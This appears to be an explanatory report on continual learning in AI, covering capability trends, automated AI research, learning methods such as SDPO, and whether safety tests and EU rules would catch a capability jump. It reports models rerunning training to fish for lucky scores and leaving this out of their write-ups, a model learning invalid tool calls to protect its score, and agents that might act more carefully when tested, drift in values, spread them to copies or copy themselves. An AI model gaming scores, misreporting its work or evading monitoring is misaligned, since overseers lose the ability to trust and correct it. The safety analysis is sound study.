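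METR (2026) updated the measure in January with more long tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either set of tasks, though the new results fit a single exponential slightly less well. For models from 2023 onwards, the estimate is about 131 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, puts growth at roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

Two years after o1, models would be about one year ahead of the old trend with a doubling every 131 days. With tenfold growth a year, they would be a little over a year and a half ahead. In both cases the lead builds gradually, so reasoning models fit a faster trend much better than a jump.

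Reasoning models may not fully explain the faster trend either, since both estimates of it include models released before o1. The figures are also getting less certain as agents improve. METR measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its results also depend somewhat on which tasks it includes.

Other technologies have also sped up without a clear jump. In AI Impacts' data, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press, and the jump at that point was no larger than the noise in nearby centuries. But changes of pace often coincide with jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. A faster trend in AI therefore doesn't rule out a jump at the same time, though METR's data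 show no obvious one.

The faster trend might not last. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its budget on a new kind of training. Increasing that amount tenfold raises total spending by 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to nearly twice the original, and a third brings it to about eleven times the original. The first increases are cheap because the computers already exist, so a new method can bring a few years of unusually fast progress.

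Continual learning could start the way reasoning models did, with developers quickly moving existing computers to a method that had used few of them. This would be a real overhang, but it would take years to use up. The comparison is weakest on the pooling of experience. Developers write or generate the practice problems for reasoning models, whereas a continual learner that improved would attract more users and so gain more experience. This feedback loop could keep growth high for longer, or its returns could diminish sooner if most users did similar work.

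### Forecasts and what has happened since

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. He didn't say when it would be solved or what would count as a solution. Since then, models with frozen weights have become able to benefit from practice by keeping better notes, which supports his claim if that counts as continual learning.

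Sholto Douglas made a bolder prediction, that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Some of the main models released from August onwards, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did very well at learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. But by early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a frontier model that kept updating its weights while in use, and none of the models Epoch tried on its own work met Epoch's standard for employees. With less than a month left in the year, the prediction looks wrong by Patel's standard of a worker who improves over six months, but it is partly right for tasks that last about a week.

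Cursor's updates and agents that learn from notes are arguably the early version that Patel expected. He also gave even odds of human-like learning in any white-collar job by 2032. That forecast is still open, and the progress of 2026 makes the date look somewhat late. The *AI 2027* co-author who replied to Patel gave the same odds for the end of 2028. The two agreed on most other things, but the co-author chose an earlier date because he expected AI systems to take over much of the research needed to find a method.

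## How automated AI research could change the timing

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which could produce a better way for models to learn. Frozen models might become good enough researchers to find it, or models might need to learn from experience before they can become good researchers. Whether good AI researchers or continual learning comes first affects how large any jump would be and how much warning people would get.

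### Research first

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish. In his reply, the *AI 2027* co-author said he thinks this is about as hard as becoming a "superhuman coder", a system that outdoes the best human programmers at the coding in AI research, which he expects in early 2028. He thinks algorithms will then improve faster, and faster again once AI does all of the research. A learning method that seems due in 2032 would therefore arrive "later that same year".

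Automated research would have to be much faster than ordinary research to produce a continual learning method by the end of 2028. Suppose the method would take until the middle of 2032 at the ordinary pace. At the start of 2028, four and a half years of work would remain, so finishing by December would require an average of four and a half times the usual speed. If faster programming can't shorten half of that work, such as waiting for large training runs, that half alone would take two and a quarter years, and the method would arrive in spring 2030 at the earliest.

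Continual learning may involve more waiting than most research topics, because developers have to check whether an agent is still improving after months in a job. Agents can do months of programming in days, but customers react no faster than before.

Greenblatt also puts research first, although his median date for drastic change was about 2032, close to Patel's. He expects full automation of AI research before models match the best human sample efficiency, because developers can work around the weakness by building many practice environments, spending heavily on computing where feedback is scarce, and training a model once for all its copies. These methods probably suit AI research better than most jobs, since much of it happens on a computer and ends in a score. Greenblatt's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime implies that the largest jump would come when models matched the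 best human learners using a similar amount of computation, which he expects to happen after AI is already doing the research.

Continual learning would then arrive in stronger models, so its absolute effect could be larger. But the jump could be smaller when measured in months of progress, because a gain equal to ten months of progress at the five-month doubling rate would equal only two months if task length doubled every month.

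The warning time would also be shorter. If getting from the first broken version to a finished one takes two years of ordinary research, it would take a little over five months at four and a half times the speed, which is about two model releases at the 2026 pace.

### Learning first

People become good researchers over years by seeing which of their hunches work out. AI agents have collectively had far more research experience than any person but have turned little of it into skill. If that is their main weakness, better frozen models will remain research assistants, and people will have to find the method for continual learning with help from AI.

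Automated research could follow quickly in that case. An AI company has records of its own agents' experiments, doesn't need customers' permission to train on them, and can test many of the results within hours. The first effect might be a moderate improvement inside one company, followed by faster progress in everything it builds.

How abrupt this speed-up became would depend on how quickly further improvements got harder to find. In a simple model, each improvement makes research faster by a factor s, while the next improvement is harder by a factor h:

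time for the next improvement = time for the last one × h ÷ s

Suppose the first improvement takes six months and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each is one and a half times as hard as the last, the second takes four and a half months and the third about three and a half. Improvements keep coming faster until something else, such as computing power, runs short. If each is two and a half times as hard as the last, the second takes seven and a half months and the third more than nine, so improvements come more and more slowly. Nobody has measured how much each improvement in continual learning would speed up research, or how much harder the next one would be.

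### Agents that work on their own learning

The June 2026 LessWrong series on continual learning treats automated AI research and continual learning as overlapping developments. Much of AI research already consists of finding better ways to update agents after release, so automating all AI research would very likely include agents that design and direct their own learning. The series predicts that agents will use experience to improve how they learn from experience.

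AI agents could direct their own learning to different degrees. An agent might choose what to practise while people decide how practice changes its weights. A more independent agent would notice a weakness, build the training data, choose the training method and check the result. In an early experiment, the Self-Improving Coding Agent rewrote its own program and tools, and its score on a test of software repairs rose from 17% to 53%, while the weights of its underlying model stayed the same.

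The overlap makes a single jump less likely, because research ability and learning ability would rise together in many small steps. But it doesn't settle which comes first. A frozen model could design the first good learner, just as programmers who were mediocre at chess wrote programs that beat grandmasters. The series allows for another possibility, that a company could automate its research and put all the resulting improvements into models before release, leaving the deployed versions frozen.

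### What agents could do by late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development".

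The success rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI had announced no frontier model that updates its weights in use. This is evidence that AI research could be automated before deployed models can learn, at least for short tasks. However, a person learns little on the job in three hours, as Greenblatt pointed out about software, so the result doesn't show whether a project of several months requires more learning. An agent would also have to succeed at many short tasks to finish a project. If a project consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success and no second attempts, the agent would finish it about 2% of the time. Some of the increase in the success rate may also come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

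#### Asking a model to invent a learning method

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, comes closest to the research-first route. It asked models to match a method that people had recently invented, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), without having seen it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe how SDPO turns a correction in the context window into a change in the weights:

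1. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message.
2. The same model rereads its attempt with the feedback in its context window. It now finds some of its own tokens less likely than before.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that, without the feedback, the model moves towards the choices it would make with it.

For each possible token, the training signal is:

signal = log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

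In one example, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". Suppose the model gave the faulty "+ 1" in its code a probability of 0.8 before reading the feedback and 0.2 after. The signal is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so training makes that token less likely. Tokens whose probability doesn't change get a signal of zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole answer one score, without indicating which part was wrong.

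SDPO raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%. An improved version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 41.2%, and SDPO matched that score with a quarter as many attempts. The model's average on tests of other abilities fell slightly, from 43.5 to 42.4. In a separate experiment, a model updated its weights while working on a single very hard problem and found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

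This is close to what Patel's rewritten paragraph required, though the experiments used short problems with clear feedback and didn't follow a model through a job. The results also offer some support for an overhang. The method's advantage over GRPO was slight in the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size, apparently because larger models make better use of feedback in the context window. If that trend continues beyond 8 billion weights, a method like this would produce a larger jump the later it arrives, because frozen models would have improved in the meantime.

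*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models. That would have covered about 125 runs of the size that Hübotter and colleagues used for their science questions, so a shortage of computing power was probably not the main obstacle.

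Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, and 15% when Epoch compared the techniques at similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Sol's technique also slowed training and seems to have drawn on methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This would be a serious fault in agents that worked on their own learning. Unless a person checked each round's improvements, later rounds would build on some that were only noise.

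Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 did not match the paper's results even when given its full text. The difficulty therefore lies in carrying out the idea as well as in having it.

Agents also struggled in a less structured test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evaluations cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. In a related study from July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

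These findings favour the view that AI will automate the routine parts of research before continual learning is solved. Frozen models have become much better at short research tasks without a breakthrough in continual learning. The evidence from 2026 doesn't strongly support either order for inventing new learning methods, since the models Epoch tested couldn't do it. Epoch's test also covers only one method and a few models, and Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

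Models also got better at learning during the same months. The models that Ou identifies as the first to gain substantially from practice at Epoch's board game are newer than Sol and Fable 5. Research skill and the ability to learn may therefore be rising together, as one would expect from the LessWrong series, but better general training could also explain both.

### Dividing the credit

If AI suddenly improved while AI systems were doing much of the research, it would be hard to tell how much continual learning had contributed, because other causes would be changing at the same time. For example, the value of the work that coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, Kinniment,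 Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Even perfect measurements would leave a problem, because each cause can strengthen the other. The table gives invented figures for how long a task AI can do after one year, if it starts at eight hours. For simplicity, progress is zero if neither change happens.

| | People do most of the research | AI does most of the research |
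|---|---|---|
| Frozen models | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| Continual learners | 16 hours | 128 hours |

The task length doubles four times with both changes. Continual learning adds one doubling if it comes alone and two if it comes after automated research. The extra doubling occurs only because agents that learn are better researchers, so it can't be attributed entirely to either change.

A developer could directly measure how much a new model gains from learning on the job, but this would leave out any gains that came from the agents that helped build the model. If those agents had been learning from experience, some of what they learned would be present in the new model's weights even with its own memory switched off.

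A developer could get a clearer answer by adding the new learning method to a model it had trained before automated research sped up. If that older model also jumped in capability, the unused ability must have been there already. If only the newest models did, most of the jump would have come from the research that had improved them.

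## Whether safety tests and rules would catch a jump

Safety testers need to know only whether a system has become dangerous, not whether a jump came from continual learning or automated research. But most of their tests, and many of the rules that rely on them, depend on people using the same model that the testers examined. A model that learned after release would differ from the tested one, even if its abilities rose slowly.

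### What a test result covers

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that freezing the weights is easy to overlook but important. It keeps the test results valid until the next version, which is tested separately. If a model keeps learning after release, the results describe a version that is no longer in use.

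Suppose a developer won't release a programming agent that can complete more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. On release day the agent completes 15%, so it passes. Some of its users are security researchers who discuss software weaknesses for good reasons, and the agent learns from these conversations. If its score rises by one point a week, it exceeds the limit in the sixth week. If the developer doesn't repeat the test for six months, the score will have reached 41% by then, and the agent will have been over the limit for about twenty weeks. If the agent had a backlog of saved records and a fast way to learn from them, its score might rise by the same amount in days.

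Weekly testing would help, but only if the developer compares each version with the limit and with the version that originally passed. On a set of 100 simulated attacks, chance alone typically moves a score of 15% by three or four points, so a one-point rise since last week would look like noise.

Refusals could weaken in a similar way. In another of the Oxford Martin examples, users who are refused reply, usually truthfully, that they are security professionals. An agent that learns from satisfied users would gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacked it. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more carefully than other users' questions.

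### Safety training would no longer come last

Developers now choose the training that shapes a model's behaviour, check the result, and leave the weights unchanged until the next version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a June 2026 post in the LessWrong series on continual learning, calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures. Continual learning would remove this advantage, because the model's work after deployment would amount to another stage of training. Employers assign work to get it done and don't select it for its effect on a model's values.

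The post compares this with how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. There is also some direct evidence, since Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls when doing so protected its score. This shows that training on real use can teach bad habits, but the trick was too narrow to show that a model's broader values would change.

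Values could also change through reflection. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and it may decide that one always comes first. A continual learner could keep that conclusion and build on it. According to the post, some agents will probably reinterpret their old values as special cases of a simpler one, much as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian. The new values could be better, but they would be hard to predict.

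If copies share a memory or their weight updates, a conclusion that one copy reaches can spread to the rest. So far, chatbots have mostly needed people's help to do this. Some chatbot personas, for example, have persuaded users to share prompts that bring the same persona back in other conversations. Copies that shared memory or updates would not need that help, and values that make an agent want to influence later copies would be especially likely to spread. Patel's argument for a jump depends on the same sharing, which would let every copy improve from what one learns in a single office but could also spread a bad lesson to all of them.

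Most of this is argument by analogy, and nobody has yet followed a frontier model's values through months of learning on the job. The post expresses cautious optimism that developers will get better at training a stable character. It describes the risks as much worse when people can't read the updates and when the updates are unbounded, meaning the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests. A developer can delete a harmful note, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But an agent that learns through notes could copy itself elsewhere by copying a few files, without stealing any weights.

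### Testing where a system is heading

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) proposes testing how a system is likely to change after release as well as its state on release day. The paper sorts continual learning into three levels by where the system stores what it learns: the context window (CL1), an external store such as a file of notes (CL2), or the system's parameters, including its weights (CL3).

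At each moment, a system has a "behavioural profile", which consists of what it can do and what it tends to do. A coding agent's profile might include its skill at finding software flaws and how often it refuses to exploit them. As the agent learns, the profile moves, and copies with different users move in different directions. The proposal for tracking this has four steps:

1. Before release, testers put many copies through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed environment for trial runs. Testers write some of the inputs, simulated users provide others, and the system chooses some of its own tasks.
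2. At regular intervals, they switch learning off and run ordinary tests of the system's abilities and behaviour.
3. They use these records to train a monitor, which predicts a copy's future test results from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.
4. After release, the monitor follows real copies. If it predicts trouble, or can no longer predict reliably, the developer pauses learning or restores an earlier state.

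In the cyberattack example, a good monitor might warn in the second week that the agent would pass 20% by the sixth.

Only small parts of this exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one example of forecasting, in which Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context window. This example covers only CL1. A few tests of CL1 and CL2 systems exist for narrow settings, but the broad sandbox and the monitor for changing weights are still proposals.

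The evidence that profiles change in unwanted ways is also uneven. In long conversations, models already become less accurate and easier to talk out of their safety rules. For weight updates, the evidence comes mainly from one-off training. In one case, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. This change was harmless, but it shows how training one trait can unintentionally change another.

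It might also be impossible to predict a learning system's behaviour beyond a short period. Weather forecasts fail after a while because tiny differences in today's conditions grow into large ones, and learning systems may behave similarly. A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. If 1,000 trial runs all end well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would be 3,000 failures among a million deployed copies. This estimate assumes that the trial runs resemble real use, but an attacker would look for inputs that the testers had missed.

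A monitor learns from past runs, which may be a poor guide to a new learning method, so it is better suited to catching gradual drift than a jump. The sandbox could be more useful for catching a jump. If a developer tried the new method there first, they might simulate months of work in days, and would probably see a large jump before any customer had the system.

### When learning makes a new model

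*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a Lawfare article by a Georgetown University law professor, discusses the legal side of the problem. Some laws decide which models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them, and others require audits. Both work less well if a model gains abilities afterward. If each user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users, and it becomes unclear which of them an audit covers.

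Continual learning also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a model's behavior. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but is least able to notice or prevent it.

#### General-purpose models in the EU

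The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model such as Claude after its first large training run, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life. The EU's AI Act therefore doesn't depend on deciding when a general-purpose model becomes new. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must assess its risks continuously instead of starting again with each version. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Training after release counts towards this total, so a smaller model could cross the threshold by learning.

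The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. It calls for quick tests at trigger points, which a developer can define by time or by the amount of training. The developer must do a full assessment when a change seriously undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the change was deliberate, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model. With some exceptions, developers also send regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

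It isn't clear how this would apply to a model that learns by itself, because its developer deliberately switched learning on but didn't choose what the model learned from any particular conversation. If what it learns doesn't count as a deliberate change, the developer only has to update its assessment "within a reasonable amount of time" after noticing the problem. A series of small updates might also escape the requirement. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a developer would release about 875 versions in six months, and perhaps none would differ enough from the one before to need a full assessment.

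A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the original developer's obligations only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so reaching that threshold would take about five trillion more. The insurance company in Wilf-Townsend's example would almost certainly stay below that. The Commission may also consider who controls the weights, so a developer that hosts its customers' separate copies could remain responsible for them.

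These guidelines don't bind the courts, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to enforce the obligations with fines since August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

#### High-risk systems

For "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, the Act does treat a substantially modified system as new, and its provider must have it assessed again. However, *Recital 128* exempts learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the changes must stay within the limits of that assessment. A provider can meet these conditions fairly easily for a hiring tool that retrains on new applications, but it would be much harder to meet them for an agent that might learn any job.

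Assessing each system separately can also miss changes in how systems work together. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. An approved update makes the first system more accurate, but the second may get worse because its makers tuned it to the old estimates. Under an amendment that became law in July 2026, these rules won't apply until late 2027 or 2028 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In June, the Commission was still preparing guidance on what counts as a substantial modification.

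### Updates that developers can test and reverse

Many of these problems are smaller if developers release updates in tested batches, as Cursor does. The weights stay fixed between updates, so developers still train, freeze, test and release in that order, only much faster. They can also keep the previous weights and return to them.

According to the LessWrong post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public. The post suggests they might keep such agents mostly internal and release tested snapshots of them. Competition could change this, especially if open models with unbounded learning turned out to be much more capable.

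Whether a company can test every version depends largely on how many there are. A shared model updated every five hours produces about five versions a day, which a company can test automatically. If a million users each had separate weights that changed daily, there would be a million new versions a day. Separate weights are expensive to serve, so companies have a financial reason to prefer a shared model, which is easier to test. But tests that fit into a five-hour cycle can't show how an agent behaves after months with one employer. Restoring an old version throws away useful lessons learned since then, and it can't undo anything the agent has already done.

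Continual learning could make some faults easier to correct. If an agent misbehaved in a situation its developer hadn't foreseen, the developer could retrain it within hours instead of waiting for the next major release. Readable memories would let monitors check what an agent has learned as well as what it does. An agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest. These benefits aren't guaranteed, because a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well.

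The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift from its tested state and automatically retesting it if it exceeds the limit. Small changes to the weights can have large effects, so developers would probably have to measure drift in the model's behaviour rather than in its weights. They could also monitor the model's internal features. If researchers knew that, say, 50 features produced its refusals, they could check those features after every update, perhaps before any change in behaviour appeared. However, current methods for finding such features assume that the model doesn't change.

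### Signs that would give early warning

The most direct sign of a jump would be rising gains from learning on work that lasts for months. Models already improve with about a week's practice at a board game. It would be more worrying if the gains kept growing through a long job, or if practice at one job made an agent better at a very different one.

More frequent updates would also matter, but only if each one still brought a similar improvement. A 0.1% improvement per update is hardly noticeable with one update a week, but it compounds to about 3.6% a week with five updates a day. Cursor already updates this often, so frequent updates alone are weak evidence of a coming jump.

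A useful safety check would be to give the same dangerous-capability tests to a new copy of a model and to copies that had been in use for a month. If the used copies scored higher, the release-day results would be out of date. If their scores differed widely from each other, testing one would reveal little about the rest.

AI companies' spending could be another clue. If they spent less on specially built practice tasks while their models kept improving at the same jobs, the models might be getting more of their skill from real work.

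Regulators may see some signs before the public does. The reports that Samwald and colleagues describe include the techniques a developer plans to use on a model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. A new learning method could appear in these reports before any model using it is released. But the staff who receive them would need time to look for it. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the code warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier, and recommended a unit to do it.
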